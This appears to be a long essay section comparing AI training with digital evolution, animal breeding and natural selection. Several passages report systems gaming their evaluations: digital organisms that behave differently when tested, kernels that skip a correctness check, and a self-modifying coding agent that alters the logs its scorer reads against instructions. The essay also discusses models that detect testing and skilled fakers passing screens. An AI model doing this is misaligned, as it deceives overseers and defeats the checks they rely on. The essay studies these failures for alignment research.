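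In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that tended to open with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The score correctly measured winning under the tournament's rules, but those rules didn't require the skilful play that the students presumably wanted.

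### Ofria's experiment

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. Caltech describes them as competing for processor time in an "artificial Petri dish", where nobody sets a target in advance. In Ofria's system, organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and so replicated faster. He wanted to study a different adaptation, robustness to damage from frequent mutations. Improvements in replication speed would have obscured it, so he tried to prevent them with a test that worked only at first.

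Ofria set the system to pause after every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest. Replication rates held steady for a while, as he had planned, and then began to rise.

He found that the test environment always supplied the organisms with the same inputs, and that mutants had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. They looked harmless in the test but replicated quickly in the normal environment, where the inputs were different. The organisms didn't need to know they were being tested, because mutations that increased replication speed everywhere except in the test didn't lead to deletion, as mutations that increased it everywhere did.

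Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms used the randomness in the inputs to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that performing the task lets an organism make two copies in the time it would otherwise make one. Suppose also that half of all copies carry a mutation and so face the test, which deletes any copy that performs the task during it. An organism that never performs the task makes one copy and loses none. One that always performs it makes two copies but loses half of them, so it also leaves one. One that performs it half the time makes 1.5 copies on average and loses a quarter of them, leaving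 1.125. After ten generations, its descendants outnumber those of either of the others by more than three to one.

Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The organisms could then no longer behave differently when he measured them. Developers face a related problem with language models that detect when they are probably being tested.

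### Surviving the copying

Even a perfect scoring rule doesn't give a designer full control over what is selected, because a candidate's success also depends on what happens when the computer copies it. In early experiments on evolving computer programs, the programs grew larger every generation and filled up with code that did nothing, until they were so big that testing them made the experiments extremely slow. Researchers eventually worked out that the useless code accumulated because random changes usually hit it instead of the working code, so a bloated program's offspring were more likely to work as well as their parent. In terms of the Price equation, bloat doesn't increase the first term, because it doesn't raise a program's own score. It improves the second term, the average change between parent and offspring, by reducing the loss that copying usually causes.

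In other experiments, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, and it fell to zero, contrary to the conventional wisdom that evolving the rate would improve results. Most mutations do harm, so lineages that don't mutate do better in the short run, but they can't improve later.

### When a language model writes the mutations

The older systems mostly made random edits. Many newer ones use a language model to propose each change, so every variant is at least plausible code.

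In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that carry out machine-learning calculations on graphics chips. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter, Sakana claimed that its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found a memory flaw in the scoring code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A speed score relies heavily on this check, because without it a kernel that skips the calculation can easily outscore those that perform it.

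Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved a coding agent, which is a language model together with the software that gives it tools and instructions. Only the software changed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each rewrite on programming tasks. In every round, an agent read the logs of its own attempts, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The new version joined an archive if it ran and could still edit code. Agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

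After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but some of the improvement carried over to another test and a newer language model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. When Zhang and colleagues gave this agent a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent with the same model solved 19 per cent. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, with the agent evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting score.

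The same method went wrong when Zhang and colleagues used it to fix a fault in how agents used tools. Given very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool, with invented results, instead of using the tool. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 with a program that looked for signs of this in the logs. One agent got a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It still had the fault, but it had altered the records that the scoring program relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the fault. A designer who automatically kept the top scorer would have kept the wrong agent. The scoring code was hidden from the agents in this run, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the code.

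Even the successful runs rely on a proxy. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, instead guides its search with a measure that covers a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. In Hyperagents, another later design, agents can also edit the procedure that modifies them, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains.

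### A criterion close to the intention

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has done much better at producing what its users wanted. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a population of programs, and a language model makes altered versions of some of the better ones. The user usually supplies the evaluator, a separate program that scores the ones in the population. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that also work correctly go back into the population.

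Mathematics suits this method because the score can be exactly what the user wants. Suppose a mathematician wants to fit as many equal discs as possible into a square. The score is the number of discs, and a short program can check that no two overlap. An arrangement that passes the check and fits more discs than the previous best is a new record, however odd it looks. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) credits AlphaEvolve with new algorithms that are provably correct, and also lists work on data-centre scheduling and circuit design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative to Google's system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

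However, people had to work hard to find such good criteria. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring methods that led it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for by looking at the results it produced.

### Evolving the language model itself

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve code without changing the language model. Qiu and colleagues instead evolved the model's parameters. On their length task, only reinforcement learning produced meaningless strings. The researchers also compared the methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has a good criterion because anyone can check whether an answer is correct. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36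 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 for the reinforcement-learning methods.

Besides the idea that an evolution strategy gains little from narrow tricks, Qiu and colleagues suggest that theirs did not cheat on the length task because of where it uses randomness. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a random choice at every fragment of text, so it has many chances to produce one that earns an undeserved reward. Their evolution strategy changes the parameters at random once, and each altered model then writes its answer without further randomness.

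Evolution strategies do exploit loopholes in other settings. Lehman and colleagues describe how a team at the University of Freiburg used one to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without making the game advance to the next. The platforms blinked and the network kept gaining points, raising the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known about the bug. If Qiu and colleagues are right about narrow tricks, this one must have been broad enough to keep working after small changes to the network.

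An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici gives some direct evidence that breadth matters. They evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and wondered whether evolution would find a well-known solution in which the robot steers smoothly. Many of the robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Watson and Ficici worked out that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, while only a tiny share produce smooth steering, because it requires a delicate balance. Spinning was also more robust to differences between robots. The robots did reach the light, so this was a success, but a cheat that many settings produce would have the same advantage over an intended solution that few settings produce.

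### Evolution with no score

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) removed the score in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Populations of more than 60,000 agents live on a grid with up to a million squares. Each agent has its own small neural network and needs water, energy and biomass, a building material. An agent that gathers enough can copy itself, with random changes to the network. Agents receive no rewards, and their networks do not learn during their lives.

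One experiment simulated a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that wandered inland often failed to find their way back and died there, leaving their biomass on the land. Total biomass was fixed, so the water could support fewer and fewer agents. In a typical run with agents that had no sense of direction, the last one died after about 185,000 steps, although the beach was rich in food. In a comparable run with agents that had a simple compass, some began travelling inland and back at around step 150,000. They cleared the beach of biomass by step 200,000, and the population remained stable until the run ended at step two million. In the largest world, this kind of foraging emerged in all four runs with a compass but in only one of the four without.

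The populations that died out show that selection for reproduction doesn't ensure that a population survives. At every step, the agents best able to reproduce at that moment did so, while the deaths on land slowly ruined the conditions for all of them.

The researchers set no score and asked for no particular behaviour, so there was no gap between score and intention. They still decided what agents need, what they can sense and what resources each action uses, and those decisions determine which behaviours help agents reproduce. For example, an agent that kills another can take its resources. Among agents with vision, attacks were fairly rare but succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, which Bejjani and colleagues see as a sign of specialised predation. A designer who wanted helpful agents would have to build a world in which helping led to more offspring, and would then be choosing a criterion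 for selection again. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, reports that Aaron Walsman, who led the project, wants to know what conditions certain behaviours need to emerge, and does not see the project as a new way to engineer AI in the near term.

### How often it happens

Lehman and colleagues' collection can't be used to estimate how often evolutionary search goes wrong, because they asked on mailing lists for surprising stories and chose the best of the 90 they received. A search that produced exactly what its designer wanted had little chance of being included. They write that a mismatch between the intended and actual criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, but that is a claim about surprises, not about all searches.

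Ordinary scientific papers are biased in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the final version as if it were the only one. Someone who read only the published results would think these problems are rarer than they are.

A fair estimate requires a measure that doesn't depend on anyone being surprised. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies one to thousands of attempts by agents to optimise algorithms and code for graphics chips. It uses three frontier models in five agent configurations and evaluates their code on held-back tasks. If an agent's score improves but its results on those tasks do not, that can count as reward hacking, even if nobody would have thought to tell a story about it.

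### Successes and failures

The successes were often as strange as the failures. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep moving after damage, so they evolved the fastest walk for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. In one of these walks, the robot flipped onto its back and moved on its elbows, though the team had assumed that it couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground. This was as much a trick as Sims's falling towers, but it counted as a success because Cully's team wanted as many different ways of walking as possible.

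In several of the failures, a candidate could interfere with the machinery that scored it. This was true of the program that deleted the answer files, the kernels that avoided the correctness check and the agent that altered its records. Designers can make such interference harder by keeping the scoring code and its data out of the candidate's reach. But that wouldn't have helped Sims, whose falling creatures didn't interfere with the scoring.

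Whether an evolved solution works in practice also depends on how much of its eventual use the test covers. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for routing signals and got solutions that seemed too small to work. He suspected a cheat, but the problem was small enough to test every possible case, and the rules handled all of them correctly. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. His score measured the right thing, but under only one set of conditions. The circuit turned out to work only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it used manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

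Most of the failures could be fixed once somebody noticed them. Anyone who watched Sims's creatures could see that they were falling instead of walking, but other failures were harder to see. Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard criterion from geology. The team was delighted with the high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could mistake them for a solution.

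## What happened when people bred living things for a trait?

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training. In "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022), a response to Yudkowsky, he says the main difference is that developers can shape training deliberately, and he suggests animal breeding as a better comparison. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them. He thinks the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of things humans do now. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

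Nobody has run that programme, but people have bred animals for thousands of years. Breeders choose the criterion, and they can change it when they dislike the results. An article on Human Progress argues that most dog breeds are gentle because owners put down aggressive dogs or don't let them breed, and that pit bulls are an exception because some breeders wanted aggression.

### The breeder's equation

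Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a special case of the Price equation:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. R is how far the average rises in the next generation. Suppose a breeder's chickens weigh 2,000 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 200 grams and a heritability of 0.4. The heaviest tenth will average about 351 grams more than the whole flock. If the breeder mates only those, their chicks will grow up to average about 140 grams more than the original flock.

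Other traits change too. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for how much a second trait changes when the breeder selects only on the first:

CR = i h₁ h₂ r_g σ₂

Here i is S measured in standard deviations (1.755 if the breeder keeps the top tenth), h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. The genetic correlation, r_g, measures how much the same genetic differences affect both traits. If the two traits are the same, r_g is 1 and the formula becomes the breeder's equation.

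If the chickens' leg-strength scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a heritability of 0.25 and a genetic correlation with weight of −0.3, each round of selection for weight lowers the average score by about 1.7 points. After ten generations, if these numbers stay the same, the average weight has risen by 1.4 kilograms, and the average bird has weaker legs than 95 per cent of the birds the breeder started with.

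Genetic correlations arise because one gene can affect several traits, or because two genes sit close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. The breeder can't find them just by looking at the birds, because the correlation visible in the flock also depends on the environment:

r_p = h₁ h₂ r_g + e₁ e₂ r_e

where e² is 1 − h² for each trait and r_e is the correlation due to things like food and housing. If good conditions make birds both heavier and stronger, so that r_e is 0.3, then r_p is about +0.11. Heavier birds on this farm have slightly stronger legs, yet breeding from them makes legs weaker.

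A breeder who measures leg strength can fix the problem without giving up much weight gain. If the breeder ranks the birds on weight plus 0.38 times leg strength, both in standard deviations, leg strength stays level and weight rises by about 115 grams a generation instead of 140.

### Chickens, turkeys and cows

Farm breeders have greatly increased the traits they selected for. Rauw and colleagues report that Dutch broilers (chickens raised for meat) grew 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 in 1996. Dutch cows gave 4,029 kilograms of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 in 1996. Better feed and management helped, but one study Rauw and colleagues cite attributes 85 to 90 per cent of the increase in broilers' weight to genetics.

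The animals also became less healthy. In a 1991 commercial broiler strain, 9.7 per cent of the birds died by six weeks, compared with 2.2 per cent in a randomly bred line descended from 1957 birds. Nearly half of the commercial birds had a cartilage defect in the leg bone, compared with about one in eighty of the others. The two lines came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole difference.

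Breeding chickens for high weight also gave them a strong drive to eat. Researchers compared a line of chickens bred to be heavy with one bred to be light. When they damaged the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control hunger, the light birds became obese, as expected, but the heavy birds did not. This suggests that selection had already broken the mechanism that stops a chicken eating when it has had enough. On the first day of life, researchers could force-feed light chicks 150 per cent more than they ate voluntarily, but they couldn't overfeed heavy chicks.

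The males of the heaviest turkey lines became so big that they injured hens when mating. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for size. They wanted meat, and mating mattered to them only as a way of getting more turkeys. This makes farm animals an awkward example of outer misalignment, because much of the harm fell on the animals, whose welfare was often not part of what the breeder intended.

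In other cases the breeder lost something too. In a 20-year experiment, ten cows selected for milk gave 10,814 kilograms per lactation, compared with 6,912 for ten unselected cows. But the selected cows took an average of 217 days to conceive again after calving, compared with 74 for the others. This delay matters to a breeder because cows start producing milk when they calve. However, an experiment with 625 cows found no difference between selected and unselected cows in how the time from calving to conception changed over the years. Rauw and colleagues describe much of the evidence on milk and disease as controversial, and their results suggest that selection for milk reduces some problems, including ovarian cysts.

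Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, so their review can't show how common these effects are. A 1990 survey of rodent selection experiments by Scholtz and colleagues gives a better idea of that. About 90 per cent of the experiments that selected for growth produced less fit or fatter animals. Only 15 per cent of those that selected for feed efficiency (growth per unit of food) had an unfavourable result. This suggests that side effects depend heavily on which trait the breeder picks, and that a slightly different criterion can avoid many of them.

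Breeders often picked traits that were easy to record. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) explains that growth is cheap to measure and fairly heritable, so selecting for it gives quick results. Breeding programmes neglected health and welfare because they cost more to measure, and fertility because it is much less heritable.

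### Selecting whole groups

A hen's egg count depends partly on her cage mates. Suppose a bully in a cage of nine hens lays 20 extra eggs a year by driving the other eight from the food, and each of them lays 10 fewer as a result. A breeder who compares individual hens will keep the bully, but one who compares whole cages will reject hers because it produces 60 fewer eggs a year than a peaceful one.

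Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested selection by cage on a line of White Leghorn chickens. He housed each male's daughters together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Housing relatives together made the cages differ genetically, so a peaceful cage was likely to contain hens with genes for peacefulness.

Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Unselected hens that lived alone, with no cage mates to hurt them, had a mortality of 9.1 per cent. Because this comparison group lived alone, we can't rule out that the second generation had an unusually bad year, but the final mortality was low either way. Annual egg production per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237, mostly because hens lived longer. Muir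 concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim these hens' beaks, a common way of limiting injuries from pecking.

In a 1976 experiment, Michael Wade selected populations of red flour beetles by how many adults they contained. Every 37 days, he founded new populations from those with the most adults in one treatment and from those with the fewest in another. Both treatments diverged from the controls within three or four generations. The controls also changed, falling from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine 37-day intervals, because selection among individual beetles continued within each population.

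Yudkowsky uses Wade's beetle experiment as a warning in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. Before the mid-1960s, some biologists believed that predators restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Wade selected groups of beetles for low numbers, under conditions much more favorable to group selection than those in nature. According to Yudkowsky, the beetles didn't restrain their breeding, and the adults instead adapted to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

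Red flour beetles are cannibals even without this kind of selection. In tests by the entomologists Flinn and Campbell, ordinary adult females ate seven eggs in four days and larvae ate twelve. Selection therefore probably strengthened an existing habit, though people sometimes retell the experiment as beetles becoming cannibals. Wade also wasn't hoping for peaceful beetles, because he wanted to know whether group selection would work at all. The experiment still illustrates premise 3 of the outer argument well, because eating the young lowers the number of adults just as effectively as laying fewer eggs does.

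Wade and Muir both selected groups, but Muir's criterion was much closer to what a farmer wants. He scored cages of hens on survival and egg production, and a cage can't score well on those if the hens are killing each other. Wade counted only adults, and a population could have few adults either because it produced few young or because it ate them.

### Foxes and dogs

In the 1950s, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Experimenters tested how each fox reacted to people and bred only from the tamest. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation were in the tamest class, whimpering for attention and licking people like dogs. The share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and later to between 70 and 80 per cent.

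The foxes are famous for traits that Belyaev didn't select for. Salon's *How foxes are domesticating themselves* (2020) lists floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats, which Belyaev took as evidence of a "domestication syndrome", a set of physical traits that comes with tameness. If he was right, these traits would be a correlated response to selection for tameness.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, so the experiment didn't start with wild animals. Farmers there may already have bred for spotted coats. They also found no convincing evidence in other domesticated species that the same traits reliably accompany tameness. In *Straw Foxes*, Zeder (2020) objected to their evaluation, and Wright and colleagues proposed a looser definition of domestication syndrome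 that would allow a different conclusion. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome* that there still isn't enough data to say the syndrome exists.

According to ScienceAlert, the critics accept that Belyaev bred tamer foxes, so the dispute doesn't affect the evidence most relevant to Christiano. Belyaev selected for a friendly disposition and got one within decades, even though tameness is much harder to define than weight.

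Dogs are the longest-running example. The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* calls them "a somewhat reassuring case study". Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds that attack people unprompted were bred for aggression. The essay also argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter directly instead of waiting for useful mutations. A language model can also represent ideas such as "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome contains.

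But the essay doesn't assume that an extremely intelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might prefer to replace us with artificial owners who play with it all day. Ordinary dogs never get the chance to do anything like this, so their good behaviour is little evidence of what they would do with more power. Breeding therefore provides almost no evidence for or against premise 5 of the inner argument.

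### You get what you screen for

Chemists breed enzymes by a method called directed evolution. They copy the gene for an enzyme with random errors, put the copies into bacteria and test the enzymes the bacteria make. They then repeat the process with the best variants. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 1993 she and Keqin Chen reported a variant of subtilisin, an enzyme that cuts up proteins. The variant was 256 times as efficient as natural subtilisin in a solution that was 60 per cent industrial solvent, where the natural enzyme works very poorly.

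Researchers in the field have a rule, "you get what you screen for". They may have to test thousands of variants, so they often replace the chemical they care about with a similar one that changes colour when the enzyme acts on it. An enzyme that becomes better at acting on the substitute may not become better at acting on the real chemical. The substitute is a proxy in the sense used earlier, and the usual precaution is to retest the best variants on the real chemical.

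Selecting for two traits at once can produce both, even if they rarely occur together in nature. Enzymes from heat-loving organisms, for example, tend to be slow at ordinary temperatures. Giver and colleagues (1998) screened an enzyme for both heat stability and activity at low temperatures. After six generations, they had a version that unfolded at a temperature more than 14 degrees higher than the original did and worked just as well at low temperatures. They found that mutations that improved both properties were very rare, but a screen that tests for both can find them. So a trade-off seen in nature may only mean that natural selection never favoured having both.

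### How well breeders correct mistakes

Christiano's argument relies on breeders correcting their mistakes as well as choosing the criterion. They do, but some mistakes take much longer to correct. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge service, describes two breeds that were selected for large offspring. Texel sheep had more and more difficult births until breeders selected against difficult births, which reduced the share of ewes that needed help. In Belgian White-and-Blue cattle, caesarean sections became almost standard, and Groen Kennisnet expects it to take many generations to correct this.

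Genetic tests have made some corrections easier. Van Marle-Köster and Visser report that breeders used them to eliminate a fatal brain disorder from Angus cattle populations. A calf can carry one copy of the gene for this kind of defect and look healthy, so breeders need the test to identify carriers.

Companies that breed laying hens now test for more than egg production. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* explains that breeders place daughters of the same male on several farms with different housing, because some families do well everywhere and others only in certain conditions. Breeders also measure several kinds of behaviour, since a hen that reacts badly to strangers may still treat her flock mates well.

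Breeding usually produces the trait that breeders measure, often damages traits they don't measure, and can often repair the damage once someone measures it and wants it repaired. I think this is substantial support for Christiano's view that the analogy with evolution makes training look more hopeless than it is. The support is strongest where developers train models directly on beneficial traits and can check the results.

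### Animals that don't understand the test

No bred animal could understand the breeder's test or outthink the breeder. A fox doesn't know that the person holding out a hand will decide whether it breeds, so it can't pretend to be tame to pass the test. A capable AI system, however, might work out what its developers are testing for and behave accordingly.

This reply is right about foxes, hens and dogs, but a test can fail even when the organisms being tested understand nothing. Ofria's digital organisms had no understanding of anything, and they still evolved to stop replicating whenever he measured them. Understanding lets a system get past tests faster and get past more kinds of them. Ofria's organisms needed many generations of mutation to get past each version of his test, which gave him time to respond. A system that understands testing in general could get past a new test on the first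 try.

The reply also doesn't apply to Christiano's own example, because humans would understand a breeding programme, and anyone who wanted children would have a reason to fake friendliness. Even so, a poor test can work if the breeder repeats it often enough. Suppose the examiners expose one faker in ten each generation and never reject a sincere person. If the children of fakers become fakers, the ratio of fakers to sincere people shrinks by a tenth each time, and after 20 generations it is about 12 per cent of what it was.

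However, that calculation assumes that the fakers stay equally easy to catch. The examiners remove the clumsy ones first, so those who remain are increasingly skilled, and the rate of exposure could fall towards zero before all the fakers are removed. If the programme also selects for intelligence, the fakers may become even more skilled. We can't learn from the breeding record whether selection would eliminate the fakers or leave the skilled ones in place, because no animal in it was capable of this kind of deception.

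The problem is most serious for the second half of Christiano's claim, in which the smartest of the friendly people run the programme and take it far beyond current human abilities. They would be well placed to catch fakers as clever as themselves, but they would have been selected by the same test, so a faker who passed it would be choosing the next generation.

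## Does natural selection have a goal that humans fail to serve?

Breeders and programmers choose what they select for, so anyone can compare their choice with the result, but nobody chose what human evolution selected for. The inner argument still assumes that inclusive genetic fitness was the criterion that shaped human beings and that human beings want other things. Critics dispute both premises, partly because they measure different things.

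### Does selection maximise anything?

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964. It gives a general rule for cases like the gene that leads an animal to help a sibling at a cost to its own offspring. A gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number its relative gains, and r is how closely they are related, which is ½ for full siblings. Hamilton showed that if these losses and gains simply add together, selection raises average inclusive fitness. After enough generations, animals should behave as if they were trying to maximise it. The biologist Alan Grafen later looked for exact links between the equations for gene frequencies and the mathematics of optimisation. In his models, if every animal already maximises its inclusive fitness among the options open to it, selection makes no further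 changes.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in a comment on Soares's 2022 essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, writes that biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they maximised inclusive fitness. The models were useful for studying how animals forage and mate, but nobody took them very seriously as descriptions of how animals decide. A bird can feed its chicks in nearly the best possible way without its brain representing fitness.

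Even the "as if" claim has limits, and the Price equation shows where they come from. Let the trait be the number of offspring itself, W, and suppose that offspring inherit their parent's type exactly. The equation becomes

ΔW̄ = Var(W)/W̄ + E(w ΔW)

The first term can't be negative, because a variance can't be negative. This is the core of what the statistician R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and the main reason for saying that selection makes organisms fitter. The second term covers changes in how many offspring each type leaves, and it can be negative and large enough to outweigh the first.

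For example, suppose organisms copy themselves and leave one offspring each on average. A new gene gives its carriers an extra 0.05 offspring, but carriers use up a resource that all the organisms need, which lowers every organism's offspring by 0.2 times the carriers' share of the population. When half the population has the gene, carriers leave 0.95 offspring and non-carriers leave 0.90. Over the next generation, selection adds 0.0007 to the average number of offspring and the extra competition subtracts 0.0027. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene keeps spreading. Once every organism has it, each one leaves 0.85 offspring and the population is dying out.

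Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well a type does depends on how common it is. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, gives a more familiar example from a biology textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take their water. These trees replace the bushes but then shade each other, and each uses so much energy on its trunk that it produces less fruit than a bush did.

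The environment can change too. Light-coloured peppered moths were well hidden from birds in England until factory soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then took over, and light ones came back when the air got cleaner. Which colour was fitter depended on the surroundings, so the moths' average fitness fell whenever those changed and rose as the better-hidden colour spread.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent with a goal from treating natural selection itself as one, and he is much more sympathetic to the first. He thinks it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent when its traits evolved to serve a common purpose. That condition fails when, for instance, some of its genes spread at the expense of the rest.

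### A measure or a target?

Sotala goes further and argues that fitness was never what selection aimed at. He imagines breeding peppered moths because he likes light ones. He starts with 100 moths in which 60 per cent of the colour genes are the light version. He lets all of the lightest moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The light version's share rises to 67.5 per cent in the next generation. Each light gene has left 45 copies on average and each dark gene 32.5, and those numbers are the genes' fitnesses.

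Sotala says it would be odd to describe him as breeding moths for fitness. He was breeding them for lightness, and the fitness numbers measure how strongly he favoured it. The equations stay the same if birds do the choosing instead. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that each of four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

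On this view, the inner argument compares the wrong things. Selection favoured caring about one's children and, in some circumstances, sexual jealousy, and people still have both traits. Sotala concludes that evolution gives weak evidence that an AI system trained towards one consistent target would go on pursuing it.

A reply beneath the essay accepts most of the biology and agrees that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand. But it objects that dark moths became common in the wild because they survived and reproduced better on sooty trees, not because their colour was picked at random. A breeder, by contrast, picks a colour first and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. The reply compares natural selection to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A tactic that wins early in training may stop winning once the program has learned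 to defend against it, but the program is training to win throughout.

Sotala answers that the traits natural selection favours can reverse completely. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill off their competitors. Once only immune bacteria are left, those that stop making the toxin save energy and take over, and later those that also stop making the antidote do the same. No bacteria are then immune, so making the toxin is an advantage again. This doesn't seem to support his argument, because every one of these changes spreads because the bacteria with it leave more copies. His better point is that AlphaGo's training pushed it towards a single goal, while humans ended up with many motives, some only loosely connected to having children.

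The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument from evolution. He agrees with the weak version, in which a motive that selection favoured for its effects keeps operating after those effects have changed. He rejects the strong version, in which human history gives good reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to depart unrecognisably from its training. According to the reply, the argument for inner misalignment only ever needed the weak version.

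A weaker form of the first premise therefore holds. Human motives exist because, in ancestral conditions, they led people to leave more copies of the genes behind those motives. That doesn't require natural selection to have a goal. A critic who posts as TekhneMakre reaches a similar position in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with the AI writer Jacob Cannell. TekhneMakre begins by calling humans misaligned with evolution but ends by conceding that evolution has no utility function, meaning no ranking of long-run futures that it plans to bring about. TekhneMakre proposes the term "selection-misaligned" for a planner that was selected for one thing but pursues another.

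Soares also accepts that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him. He suggests that a powerful AI system might look at humans' muddled wishes and conclude that we aren't coherent enough to have clear goals either.

### Counting people

Cannell thinks human evolution is a success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and says that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) projects 8.3 billion people for July 2026. Cannell adds that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of extinct civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, though, since we would also find none if almost no species became that intelligent.

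TekhneMakre objects that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number. The earlier example of a dying population in which a harmful gene spreads to everyone is a version of TekhneMakre's. The Price equation supports this objection. Relative fitness averages 1 by definition, whether there are eight thousand humans or eight billion, so population growth can't raise the average.

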